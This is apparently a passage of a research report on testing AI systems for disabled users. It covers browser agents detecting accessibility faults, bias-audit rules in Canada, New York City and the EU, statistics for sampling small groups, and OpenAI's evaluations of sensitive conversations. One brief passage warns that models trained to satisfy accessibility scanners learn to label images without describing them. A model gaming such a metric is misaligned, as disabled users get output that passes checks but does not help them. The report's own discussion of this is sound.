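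Four researchers trained in accessibility also disagreed about this when they examined 324 items from nine pages (Cohen's kappa was only 0.24). One disagreement was about whether "Submit" is clear enough on a page with a single form. The judges agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with one another. None of the four was recruited as a screen-reader user, and Calò and colleagues say that disabled people should test whether these faults are real barriers.

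The study also warns against training models to get high scores from scanners. Rewarding a model for giving every image a label does little to teach it to write labels that describe the images.

### Whether AI agents can find the problems

Many faults appear only when someone uses the page. A menu may look fine in the code but be impossible to open from the keyboard. A browser agent, a model that can click, type and scroll, could in principle find such faults by using the page.

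*Can Browser Agents Detect Accessibility Issues?* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called A11yDetectBench to test this. ("A11y" is short for "accessibility".) Experienced reviewers recorded 121 problems in working copies of a shop, the shop's administration pages, the coding site GitLab and a Reddit-style forum. Two reviewers had to agree on each problem. The problems concern keyboard use, links, error and status messages, and focus, which includes the visible marker that shows keyboard users where they are on the page.

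The benchmark contains 686 tasks built from these records. Each problem appears in three versions. The first specifies both the element and the rule to check, as in "can a keyboard user reach the Collapse sidebar button?", the second specifies only the rule, and the third specifies only the broad type of problem. Another 121 tasks present an element that the reviewers had repaired, to test whether the agent raises a false alarm. The remaining 202 require a complete list of problems.

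Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6, running each task three times. The table gives GPT-5.5's results. The last two columns come from the list tasks that named only the broad type.

| Type of problem | Found, given element and rule | Found, given rule only | Found, given type only | Affected elements listed | Listed items that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | 85% | 46% | 30% | 38% | 31% |
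| Focus | 81% | 31% | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Errors and status | 68% | 47% | 36% | 40% | 40% |
| Links | 65% | 56% | 35% | 33% | 43% |

GPT-5.5 was fairly good at confirming a problem when told where to look. It also correctly cleared 89% to 100% of the repaired elements, depending on the type, so it wasn't simply answering yes every time. Kimi-K2.6 found more of the link problems (93%) but wrongly flagged 31% of the repaired focus elements.

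The drop in scores across the first three columns somewhat exaggerates the difficulty. An agent gets credit only for reporting the one problem chosen for that task, so with a broad prompt it can report a different, genuine problem and still score zero. The list tasks don't have this flaw, and agents also did poorly on them. On focus, GPT-5.5 missed 97% of the affected elements, and about 32 of every 33 items it listed were wrong or matched nothing in the reviewers' records.

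Giving the agent twice as many steps made little consistent difference. Adding W3C's explanation of the keyboard rule cut GPT-5.5's success on named elements from 94% to 73%. A small program that pressed the Tab key repeatedly and noted which controls it reached did help. With those notes, GPT-5.2's lists of keyboard problems covered 67% of the affected elements, up from 10%, and the share of correct items rose from 47% to 88%. The agents seem to know the rules well enough but to be bad at collecting the evidence, which is encouraging because ordinary software can collect much of it for them.

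Chen and colleagues caution that four applications don't represent the web, that they tested only selected checks with one agent framework, and that their reviewers may have missed problems. Some of the "wrong" items could therefore be real faults. The repaired elements appear only in tasks that name the element, so they don't show how often an agent would raise false alarms while searching a page without faults. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

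### Repairing real bugs

*A11y-Bench* (Tschoner, 2025), a master's thesis at TU Wien, tested whether three downloadable models could fix 51 accessibility bugs that developers had already fixed in three open-source projects. A repair counted if it passed the project's own tests. Only one of the 51 bugs was fully repaired by any of the models.

Much of this failure may be due to the experiment's set-up. The models worked through a fixed sequence of steps (find the relevant files, write a change, test it) and couldn't explore the project freely. Half of the 148 recorded attempts produced no change to the code, a category that includes errors while the software was still looking for the right files. In one project, 36 of 39 attempts produced no change, yet the only success came from that project. Tschoner also halved the usual number of attempts to save money, and the whole experiment cost $11.

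The changes the models did write tended to be too small, touching 37% fewer files than the developers' own repairs. This weakness is plausible because accessibility bugs often span several files. But the thesis is weak evidence about current coding agents, which are far stronger and can run the tests themselves.

Automatic repair can also introduce accessibility violations. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026) studied models that rewrite pages inside the user's browser, and found that new violations were, if anything, more frequent on sites that were already accessible. It proposes checking each change before applying it. In a test with 57 planted violations, the checker found all of them and rejected every harmful change.

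### Did AI coding cause the 2026 rise in errors?

The average number of accessibility errors that WebAIM detects on a popular home page rose by 10% in 2026. *AI Is Breaking the Web Faster Than It's Fixing It* (Gullo, 2026) reports that many practitioners blame "vibe coding", in which someone generates a page from a prompt and publishes it as is. WebAIM's 2026 report also pointed to third-party code and "automated or AI-assisted coding practices" (quoted in Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement*).

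The timing gives this explanation little support. WebAIM recorded a larger rise in errors (13.6%) between 2023 and 2024, before tools that build a whole site from a prompt were in wide use. Errors then fell by 10.3% in 2025, while AI coding was spreading, and were still slightly below their 2024 level in 2026. A steadily growing cause wouldn't by itself produce a rise, a fall and another rise. The share of failing pages only returned to its 2024 level, so the latest setback undid one year's improvement, not six years of progress as Gullo says.

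None of this rules out the possibility that AI is adding errors. Other changes could have hidden its effect in 2025, and the effect may have become large enough to matter only in the past year. Agiledrop reports that the use of ARIA, code that describes controls to screen readers, grew by 27% in a year, and that pages with it average 59.1 errors while pages without it average 42. AI-generated code could explain some of that growth. But complicated pages need ARIA more and have more places for errors, so the comparison doesn't show that ARIA causes errors, let alone that AI does.

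The benchmarks can't settle the question either. They show that models write faulty pages, but the average home page is faulty too, and the relevant comparison is with the page a person would otherwise have written. Even if AI wrote cleaner code than people do, it could still increase the number of errors per page by making it easier to add more to each one.

Researchers could first check whether the same rise appears in other data. HTTP Archive (2025) scans 17 million sites a month with a different tool and includes inner pages, so a matching rise there would make it less likely that WebAIM's sample or scanner explains the result. Researchers would then need to know which pages AI had written, probably from developers' own records, since it is hard to tell from finished code who or what wrote it. They could then follow the same sites before and after their developers adopted AI tools, and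 compare them with similar sites whose developers didn't. A randomised trial would isolate the effect of AI better. Researchers would give developers the same brief, let half of them use AI, and have auditors examine the pages without knowing which were made with AI.

<!-- Note to the editor, not for print: AIMAC's score formula, ranking and spread between models are left out. They appear only on page S4, which the researcher asked you to confirm because it is probably the same site as one the tool refused as "not to be used". No confirmation came with the material, so nothing here draws on S4. Intopia's results cover the spread between models instead. If you clear S4, the missing details belong after the paragraph on AIMAC's prompts. -->

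## Rules on which groups must be tested

An AI system's errors depend on who is using it, so a testing rule has to specify which users' results count. Canada, New York City and the European Union do this quite differently. Only the Canadian rule centers on disabled people, and it is voluntary.

### Canada's standard

Accessibility Standards Canada published *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2) in December 2025. The agency is part of the federal government but has no power to enforce its standards.

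Clause 11.1.3 requires organisations to report an AI system's performance "using disaggregated results for people with disabilities". It doesn't specify which disabilities, so a single figure for all disabled users would apparently be enough. Suppose a dictation service tests 100 disabled people who all dictate the same amount. Ninety are blind or use wheelchairs, have typical speech and get an error rate of 5%, while the other ten have dysarthria and get 50%. The overall error rate for disabled users is 9.5%, which doesn't match the rate for either group.

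Under clause 11.2.1, risk assessments must give priority to risks for disabled people, on the grounds that harm affects them most. An assessment can't consider only the risks and benefits to the majority. The clause doesn't specify how much weight the prioritized risks should get, which is the harder question for anyone combining results into one score.

Clause 11.2.3 bases the choice of accuracy measures on the risk assessment. If a clinic finds that the worst danger for patients with aphasia is an invented sentence they can't spot, it has to measure invented text as well as word error rate. The clause only recommends separate figures for disabled people, but clause 12.2.3 requires them from any organisation that uses a risk assessment framework.

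The standard requires systems to perform "comparably" for disabled people and others, but sets no pass mark. Organisations must agree thresholds for unacceptable harm with national disability organisations. Where the possible harm is serious or irreversible, they can't use a lack of quantifiable certainty as a reason to delay acting. This matters for small groups because a test with a dozen speakers rarely produces certainty.

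Clause 11.2.6 goes beyond testing and says organisations may not subject disabled people to AI-assisted decisions without their informed consent and an equivalent alternative, meaning one that is as available, quick, cheap and convenient as the AI-assisted process. A bank whose software approves loans in a minute couldn't offer a three-week manual review as the alternative.

### Can better data protect outliers?

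Clause 11.2.6 is meant to address what the standard calls statistical discrimination, the harm that reasoning from averages does to people far from the average. (Economists usually use the phrase to mean judging a person by the average of their group.) A model is most accurate on cases that resemble many of its training examples. Disabled people differ from one another as well as from the average, so data that includes them in proportion to their numbers still contains few examples of each kind of person. The standard concludes that proportional representation can't solve the problem.

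About 0.6% of Americans have aphasia, so a proportional sample of 10,000 speakers would include about 60 people with aphasia. If the mix of diagnoses matched the one in the audit of transcription services, about three of the 60 would have global aphasia.

A larger sample doesn't always help. Suppose a hiring tool is trained on 1,000 past employees who had a gap in their work history. For 900 of them the gap had ordinary causes, and 60% left within a year. The other 100 had been in medical treatment, and only 10% left within a year. If the tool's data includes the gap but not the reason, it will predict a 55% chance of leaving within a year for everyone, which is far too high for the 100 even though the data represents them exactly. Giving the 100 as much total weight as the 900 changes the prediction to 35%, which is wrong for both groups.

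Recording the reason for the gap would fix the prediction. But applicants would have to tell a prospective employer about their medical history, and many would sensibly refuse.

The standard is right about proportional representation, but training data can still help. Moure and colleagues halved Voxtral's error rate on dysarthric speech with a training set that was far from proportional because it consisted entirely of impaired speech. The model still did badly on recordings of severely impaired speech, so the standard's argument seems strongest for the people who differ most from everyone else.

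Clause 11.2.6 is also broader than the argument for it. It covers every disabled person and every AI-assisted decision, but a wheelchair user with typical speech is not an outlier to a speech recogniser. The breadth has a practical justification, because an organisation can't easily tell who will be an outlier, and asking people about their disabilities is intrusive. Offering the alternative to everyone may be the simplest way to comply.

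### The Trust Meter

The *Trust Meter Technical Specification*, published in May 2026 by OCAD University, an art and design university in Toronto, develops the argument further. Three of its contributors also sat on the committee that wrote the standard, so it is not independent support. It contains no meter, despite its name, and prescribes no particular technique.

According to the specification, data on people with one attribute and data on people with another also don't show how a system will treat people with both. If two unrelated conditions each affect 1% of the population, only one person in 10,000 has both, so a developer is unlikely to have data on many of them.

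Its main technical suggestion is to compare each new case with the training data and send unusual ones to a human reviewer. This could work well for slurred speech, which sounds different from most recordings. It wouldn't help the job applicant whose gap came from medical treatment, because the data doesn't include the reason for her gap, so her record looks like those of the 900 other people with gaps.

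Reviewers' attention tends to drift when errors are rare, so OCAD University suggests inserting artificial cases with known answers to check that they are still paying attention. Reviewers also need to know enough to recognise a bad answer about an unusual person.

The people who would make the decision without AI may also be biased against unusual cases, and training can reduce that bias but not eliminate it. Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 20% of qualified disabled applicants and 10% of other qualified applicants. That gap is serious, but if managers working without the tool wrongly reject 30% of qualified disabled applicants, withdrawing it would leave those applicants worse off.

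This complicates the Canadian standard's reliance on alternatives. Accessibility Standards Canada requires the people who make or supervise the alternative decision to have expertise in the needs of disabled people, which is sensible but doesn't show that their decisions are better than the software's. An organisation could check by giving them the same test cases as the software.

### New York City's bias audits

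New York City's Local Law 144 is binding but much narrower. Since July 2023, the city has barred employers from using certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and give candidates ten business days' notice.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out what the auditor has to calculate:

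impact ratio = selection rate of a category / selection rate of the most selected category

If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each category that scored above the median for all applicants, so an applicant who just misses the median counts the same as one whose answers the software couldn't understand.

The categories are sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not disability. The city took them from the form employers use to report their workforce to the federal government. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, calls the audits "disparate impact" audits because they measure only one kind of bias against a narrow set of groups.

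An auditor may also leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The city's worked example, a tool that screened 2,571 applicants, shows the effect. The table gives five of the example's 14 combined categories, with shares calculated from the numbers of applicants.

| Category | Applicants | Share of data | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
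| White men | 412 | 16.0% | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 8.8% | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women | 32 | 1.2% | 46.9% | 0.90 |
| Native American men | 24 | 0.9% | 45.8% | 0.88 |
| Native American women | 17 | 0.7% | 41.2% | 0.79 |

The auditor could leave out Native American women, who have the lowest ratio of all 14 categories and the only one below 0.8. Federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination.

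The published summary must still give the number of applicants in the excluded category, its selection rate and the auditor's reason for excluding it, so anyone can work out the ratio. Caution is also warranted because the group is small. If the tool had selected one more of the 17 women, their ratio would have been 0.90.

The 2% rule does not currently affect disabled applicants, because no audit has to count them. But it would if the city added types of disability to the list and kept the rule. About 1% of people stutter and 0.6% have aphasia, so an auditor could normally leave both groups out of the ratios.

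The law has no pass mark either. Employers don't have to take any specific action because of an audit's results, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Other laws against discrimination still apply, and the department passes discrimination complaints to the city's human rights commission.

The same guidance lets employers rely on data pooled from several companies, even if those companies were hiring for different kinds of job. Pooling can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool selects 80% of white and 60% of Asian applicants for engineering jobs, and 40% and 30% for sales jobs. The impact ratio for Asian applicants is 0.75 in both. If 800 of 1,000 Asian applicants apply for engineering jobs and the rest for sales, while 800 of 1,000 white applicants apply for sales jobs and the rest for engineering,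 the pooled selection rates are 54% for Asian applicants and 48% for white applicants. The audit would then show no disparity against Asian applicants.

Pooling has concealed disparities in practice. Audits of pymetrics, a hiring platform that assesses applicants, found no significant racial disparities because they looked at outcomes in aggregate, according to *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026). A later Stanford-led study found that if the tool had selected Asian applicants at the same rate as the most selected racial group for each position, roughly 29,000 more of their applications would have advanced.

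### Disability and accent in a job interview

The city had some reason to leave disability out. Employers usually don't know which applicants are disabled, and US law limits what they may ask. The city also forbids auditors to infer missing demographic data, so they couldn't calculate selection rates for disabled people from ordinary hiring records. But the rules allow test data when those records are insufficient, so the city could require auditors to recruit disabled volunteers to take the same assessment.

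Present audits would miss the kind of harm alleged in a March 2025 complaint. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups filed it with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission on behalf of a Deaf, Indigenous woman who worked at Intuit, the maker of TurboTax. She had applied for a promotion that required a video interview on HireVue's platform. The complaint alleges that Intuit refused her request for a human captioner and then turned her down, with feedback advising her to practise "active listening". It also alleges that automated assessment of speech disadvantages Deaf applicants.

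Intuit called these allegations entirely without merit and said that it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants. HireVue said that the complaint was wrong about the technology and that Intuit hadn't used an AI-based assessment in the interview.

New York's law doesn't apply in Colorado, and an audit under it wouldn't have examined how the system treated deaf applicants. If an automated score had carried the most weight in the decision, the auditor would have compared scores only by sex and race. If HireVue is right that people judged the interview, the law wouldn't have required an audit at all. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection specifically excludes software that only transcribes an interview, even though a manager who reads a garbled transcript may well think less of the applicant.

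The law would not have required the employer to give her a captioner either. Employers must tell candidates how to request an accommodation or another selection process if other laws make one available, but the city's rules do not require them to provide an alternative process. Clause 11.2.6 of the Canadian standard would require one.

Racial categories can also miss differences in how people speak. In *Accent bias*, Schlosser (2026) reports on a University of Washington study in which OpenAI's and Google's models gave Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower marks than British and American speakers. All of them read the same script, so differences in what they said can't explain the scores. Pronunciation may be fair to mark in a language test, but it is usually a poor reason to reject a job applicant.

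A bias audit would put Chinese immigrants in the same category as Asian Americans who grew up speaking English. A tool might select 50% of white applicants and 50% of Asian applicants with American accents, but only 25% of Asian applicants with Chinese accents. If the last group made up a tenth of all Asian applicants, the overall selection rate for Asian applicants would be 47.5% and their impact ratio would be 0.95, which looks harmless.

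Accent seems to matter more in some tasks than in others. *VIBE* (2026) tested several audio models on 24 speakers with different first languages. Its measure of accent bias averaged 8.25 when the models gave advice but only 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates, the lowest of five tasks. That is mildly reassuring about hiring, but a small average bias can still decide who gets an interview when many candidates have similar scores.

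### Enforcement in New York

Even the narrow audits are not easy to enforce. In a December 2025 audit, New York's State Comptroller called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city had found one.

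According to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose that they used AI. Complaints are unlikely to reveal these violations, because the city asks people who complain to name the tool and describe its type, and an applicant who never received a notice may not know that an employer used one.

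The city has promised improvements, according to the title of DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department has become more aggressive in general under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, and has more money and staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Better enforcement would produce more audits, but they would still leave out disability. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect employees, which might be an opportunity to reconsider which groups the audits must cover.

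### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding and covers far more than hiring, but it mostly lets developers choose the groups. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for recruitment, education and access to essential public services. Developers must document how accurate such a system is for the specific groups they intend it to be used on. Their instructions to customers must include this information "when appropriate". Training and test data must also suit those groups.

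The Act doesn't list disabilities that every developer must cover in testing. A company selling interview software could report results by sex and age and argue that these were the relevant groups. A regulator could disagree, since disabled people also apply for jobs, but the Act contains no list or minimum sample size that either side could cite.

High-risk systems must also meet the EU's existing accessibility requirements, which overlap heavily with the web standards that auditors already use. These requirements cover whether disabled people can operate the product. An interview platform could have properly labelled buttons and adjustable captions and still fail to recognize most of what a person with dysarthria says.

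Many of the products that disabled people depend on most, such as ordinary dictation software and apps that describe photographs, generally fall outside the high-risk category. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

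<!-- Note to the editor, not for print: no page came with the material for the Intuit and HireVue complaint or for the EU AI Act. Both passages rest on general knowledge, and the postponed dates on the state-of-AI summary, so please check them before publication. The complaint's current status could not be confirmed and is left out. -->

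## How to sample small groups and read the results

None of these rules sets a minimum number of people to test in each group, and a random sample of users rarely includes enough people from each. About 0.6% of Americans have aphasia, so a random sample would need about 53,500 people to include 321 of them, the number of speakers in the audit of transcription services. For a condition that affects 0.06%, a sample of 10,000 would include about six people with it, and finding 321 would take a sample of about 535,000.

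Evaluators usually oversample small groups, which means deliberately recruiting more people from them than a random sample would contain. For example, they can find people with aphasia through clinics, support groups or research archives. The group's own result needs no correction for oversampling, but the overall score does, so evaluators have to weight each group's error rate by its real share of users.

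In the earlier example, a voice assistant errs on 4% of requests from 99% of its users and on 30% from the other 1%. If an evaluator tests 500 people from each group, with one request each, the plain average over all 1,000 will be about 17%. Weighting each group by its share of users brings the average back to the correct 4.26%.

Oversampling makes the overall score slightly less precise. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, would be 0.64 percentage points with 1,000 people chosen at random and 0.87 points with the even split. But the random sample would include only about ten people from the small group, so the standard error of their result would be about 14 points, compared with two points for the even split.

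Reweighting corrects only the imbalances the evaluator knows about. If a support group supplies mostly people with mild aphasia, the result for aphasia will look too good. The evaluator can also weight by severity if somebody knows how common each level is, but no weight can make up for people missing from the sample.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an app reads 100 medicine labels aloud and gets every one right. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

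upper limit ≈ 3 / n

An app that reads labels aloud to blind people could read 100 test labels perfectly and still misread 3% of labels in use. At that rate, a person who scanned two labels a day would hear a wrong reading about every 17 days. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 test labels without a mistake. If n is the number of labels tested, a single mistake raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

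This rule assumes that every trial brings new information. Speech tests often have many recordings from few people, and a recogniser that struggles with one recording of a person will probably struggle with the next. The evaluator can estimate how many independent recordings the sample is worth:

effective sample size = k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of speakers, m is the number of clips from each, and ρ is the correlation between error rates on clips from the same speaker. With 20 speakers, 100 clips each and a correlation of 0.3, the 2,000 clips give about as much information as 65 independent ones. A million clips from each speaker would raise that only to 67. An evaluator limited to 400 clips should take ten from each of 40 speakers rather than 20 from each of 20, because the first sample is equivalent to 108 independent clips and the second to 60.

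People cost more to recruit than clips cost to record, so one clip per person isn't ideal either. For a fixed budget, the best number of clips per speaker is

m = √[(cost of a speaker / cost of a clip) × (1 − ρ) / ρ]

If recruiting a speaker costs $200, transcribing a clip costs $2 and the correlation between clips from the same speaker is 0.3, the most efficient number of clips per speaker is about 15. More clips per speaker make sense if the aim is to train a recogniser or to measure how well it works for each individual.

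Clustering also makes a result of zero failures weaker evidence. If 2,000 clips from 20 speakers contain no failures, the failure rate appears to be below 0.15% by the rule above, but the sample includes only 20 people. If the system failed completely for 14% of the group, a sample of 20 speakers would still have a 5% chance of including no one from that 14%.

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) showed how much treating clips from the same speaker as independent can affect the results. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, they reanalysed the 2020 audit of speech recognisers on Black and white speakers. The matched data had 4,282 clips but only 105 speakers. When they treated every clip as independent, they found strong evidence that race and gender interacted, so that the error rate for Black men, for example, wasn't just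 the sum of separate effects. When they averaged each speaker's clips first, the confidence intervals became much wider and the evidence for an interaction disappeared, though the separate effects of race and gender remained.

### Dividing a test budget

An evaluator with money for 1,000 participants has to decide how many to recruit from each group. The right split depends on whether she wants one overall result or a reliable result for every group.

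Suppose she wants to estimate the total harm that a system's errors do:

total = sum over groups of (w × c × e)

For each group, w is its share of users, c the cost of a failure and e the error rate. If individual results in a group have a standard deviation of s, and she tests n people from it, the group adds (w × c × s)² / n to the variance of the estimated total. Testing one more person reduces that by roughly (w × c × s)² / n². If this reduction were larger in one group than in another, she could improve the estimate by moving a participant to it. The best division therefore makes the reduction equal everywhere, which happens when

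n is proportional to w × c × s

If recruiting costs differ between groups, the evaluator should also divide each group's sample size by the square root of its cost per person. A group that is four times as expensive to recruit gets half as many people as it otherwise would.

If she wants equally precise results for all groups, each group's sample size n must be proportional to s², because the variance of its result is s² / n. The group's share of users and how serious failures are for that group don't affect n.

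The table applies both rules to the voice assistant, with one request per person. The 95% margins are approximate, especially for the smallest samples.

| Aim | Large group | Small group | Margin, large group | Margin, small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 990 | 10 | ±1.2 points | ±28 points |
| Best total, equal costs | 977 | 23 | ±1.2 points | ±19 points |
| Best total, small group's failures cost ten times as much | 809 | 191 | ±1.4 points | ±6.5 points |
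| Equally precise results | 155 | 845 | ±3.1 points | ±3.1 points |

A precise estimate of the total is the right aim when a developer must choose between two versions of a system for everyone and wants the one that does less harm overall. Equal precision for each group is better when the individual results matter, such as when a speech clinic is deciding whether to recommend the assistant to its patients or a regulator requires it to work for every group. A margin of 19 points would be useless to the clinic, even if it had little effect on the total.

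Most evaluations for disabled users seem closer to the second kind. A reasonable compromise is to set a minimum precision for each group and use the rest of the sample to make the overall estimate more precise.

The evaluator doesn't know s before the test, so she has to estimate it from a small pilot or make a cautious guess. For results that are either right or wrong, s is largest at an error rate of 50%. If she assumes that error rate for every group, the sample sizes will be equal.

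Equal group sizes can be a poor choice for word error rates, though. In the 2025 Speech Accessibility Project challenge, the standard deviation of the winning system's error rates was just over four times as large among speakers with Parkinson's disease as among speakers with ALS. Estimating both groups' average error rates with equal precision would take about 18 times as many speakers with Parkinson's disease as with ALS. That ratio is uncertain and doesn't justify testing only five people with ALS, but it shows that the group with the most recordings may still need more.

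### Using data from other groups

Evaluators can't always recruit more people, particularly when they want to study combinations of characteristics. Herlihy and colleagues used a sample of 5,000 hospital patients with diabetes. Of the 2,689 women, 620 were over 80, and only six of those were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of gender, age and race had fewer than 25 patients.

Their method, structured regression, uses what happens to other groups to improve the estimate for a small one. It builds each group's result from an overall level, separate adjustments for gender, age and race, adjustments for facts such as earlier hospital visits, and a final adjustment for that particular combination. The software chooses the adjustments that minimise

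sum over groups of [(prediction − raw result)² / variance of raw result] + λ × (total size of the adjustments)

If λ is zero, the predictions equal the raw results, and if it is very large, every group gets the same average. The software tries different values of λ and keeps the one that best predicts data it has set aside.

To test this, Herlihy and colleagues trained a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They treated its results on 73,988 admissions as the truth, then repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 and tried to estimate those results from each sample. Structured regression was much more accurate than raw results for small groups. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two simpler statistical methods were about as accurate, so the main advantage of structured regression is that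 it provides these intervals.

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to several organisations that use the same AI model. A hospital with six patients in some group could use results from other hospitals, which would have to share only each group's average and size, not patients' records. SureMap also adds up the effects of characteristics such as age and sex. It weights these effects using a formula that estimates the method's own expected error, so evaluators don't have to set aside scarce data.

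In one test, the organisations were 49 US states and Puerto Rico, each checking a model that predicted people's incomes. With a tenth of the data, SureMap typically halved the error of the raw estimates, and it improved them for 48 of the 50. In another test, on 20 collections of speech transcribed by a small version of Whisper, it cut the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5 in every collection.

These are impressive gains, but both methods achieve them by pulling unusual results towards those of other groups. Khodak and colleagues warn that this biases the results towards "less disparity". A simpler formula, one of the methods that Herlihy and colleagues used for comparison, shows the danger:

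estimate = average + [τ² / (τ² + s²/n)] × (raw result − average)

Suppose the average error rate is 10%, the spread of true error rates between groups (τ) is 5 points, and s is 30 points. If a system fails six of 12 people with global aphasia, the raw error rate is 50% but the formula gives 20%. With 1,200 people and the same raw rate, it would give 49%. Yet six failures among 12 people are strong evidence of a serious problem, because if the true rate were 20%, six or more would occur only about 2% of the time.

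The formula goes wrong because it relies on the assumption that groups rarely differ much from the average, which an evaluator of disabled users should doubt. Adding up the effects of each trait may not help either. Age and sex might contribute separately to an error rate, but a speech recogniser that works on slow speech and on slurred speech could still fail on speech that is both.

The published tests don't settle how serious this is. They grouped people by race, sex and age, not disability, and mostly measured accuracy averaged over groups, so a method could score best while badly misjudging one group. Khodak and colleagues also left out groups with fewer than 40 people in the full data, because they had no reliable true values to compare the estimates with. SureMap was no longer better than older methods when results included some very large errors, as word error rates for people with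 severe speech impairments often do.

An evaluator can still use such methods to plan a study or to avoid overreacting to a small sample. But she should publish the raw result, the number of people and the interval beside the smoothed estimate. If the raw and smoothed results are far apart, the best response is to recruit more people from that group. She also shouldn't treat a wide interval as evidence that a model works equally well for every group. Herlihy and colleagues couldn't detect any difference between groups in how often the hospital model missed patients who would return, and they attributed this to small samples rather than to equal performance.

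### Searching for rare conversations

Sometimes evaluators can't recruit the users most at risk because nobody can identify them before they use the system. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At those rates, about 700,000 users would show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, and 1.5 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A random sample of 10,000 weekly users would include only about seven from the first group and 15 from the second.

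Messages are even harder to sample, since only 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Developers therefore use software to pick out likely cases. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Ten million messages would include 1,000 real cases. The detector would find 900 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one in 12 flagged messages would be real. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.

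The 100 missed messages are a bigger problem for an evaluator, because they are probably the indirect ones, which a chatbot may also fail to recognise. A reviewer who read unflagged messages at random would find about one in every 100,000. A more efficient method is to sample heavily from messages the detector nearly flagged and lightly from the rest, then count each reviewed message as 1 divided by its chance of selection. A single real case in the lightly sampled part can still make the estimate jump, because it may count as thousands.

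After evaluators find the cases, someone still has to judge the answers, and experts disagree on some of them. Pairs of clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

### Hard cases and everyday use

Because real cases are rare, OpenAI also tests its models on conversations chosen to be difficult. In October 2025 it compared an updated GPT-5 with the August version on more than 1,000 such conversations in each of three areas. The table shows the share of responses that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines, and compares the improvement with its estimates for real conversations.

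| Area | August version, hard cases | October version, hard cases | Reduction, hard cases | Reduction, real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The 8% comes from cases OpenAI chose because they were likely to produce bad answers, and OpenAI says the error rates don't represent normal use. It therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandled 8% of conversations with people who had symptoms of psychosis. For real conversations, OpenAI published the reductions but not the rates themselves, so readers can't tell how often a person in crisis got a bad response before or after the update.

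Like the hardest recordings in the dysarthria study, hard cases can also exaggerate improvement, because some of the old model's failures on them were probably bad luck. This may partly explain why two of the three reductions were larger on the hard cases than in real conversations.

A new model can fail more often than the old one on hard cases but less often in actual use. Suppose 2% of conversations about self-harm resemble the hard test. The old model fails in 8% of those and 0.5% of the rest, for an overall failure rate of 0.65%. The new one fails in 12% of the hard conversations but only 0.2% of the rest, for an overall rate of 0.44%. To calculate the failure rate in use from test results, an evaluator has to know how common each kind of conversation is and test the ordinary kinds too.

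Something similar may have happened in August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports a test in which simulated users hold long conversations designed to provoke bad responses. On self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol gave acceptable responses 90.1% of the time, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced, so the share of unacceptable responses tripled. But OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the model on real users, and the score on its other hard self-harm test, which uses fixed conversations, barely changed (from 93.7% to 93.4%). OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate why the results differed.

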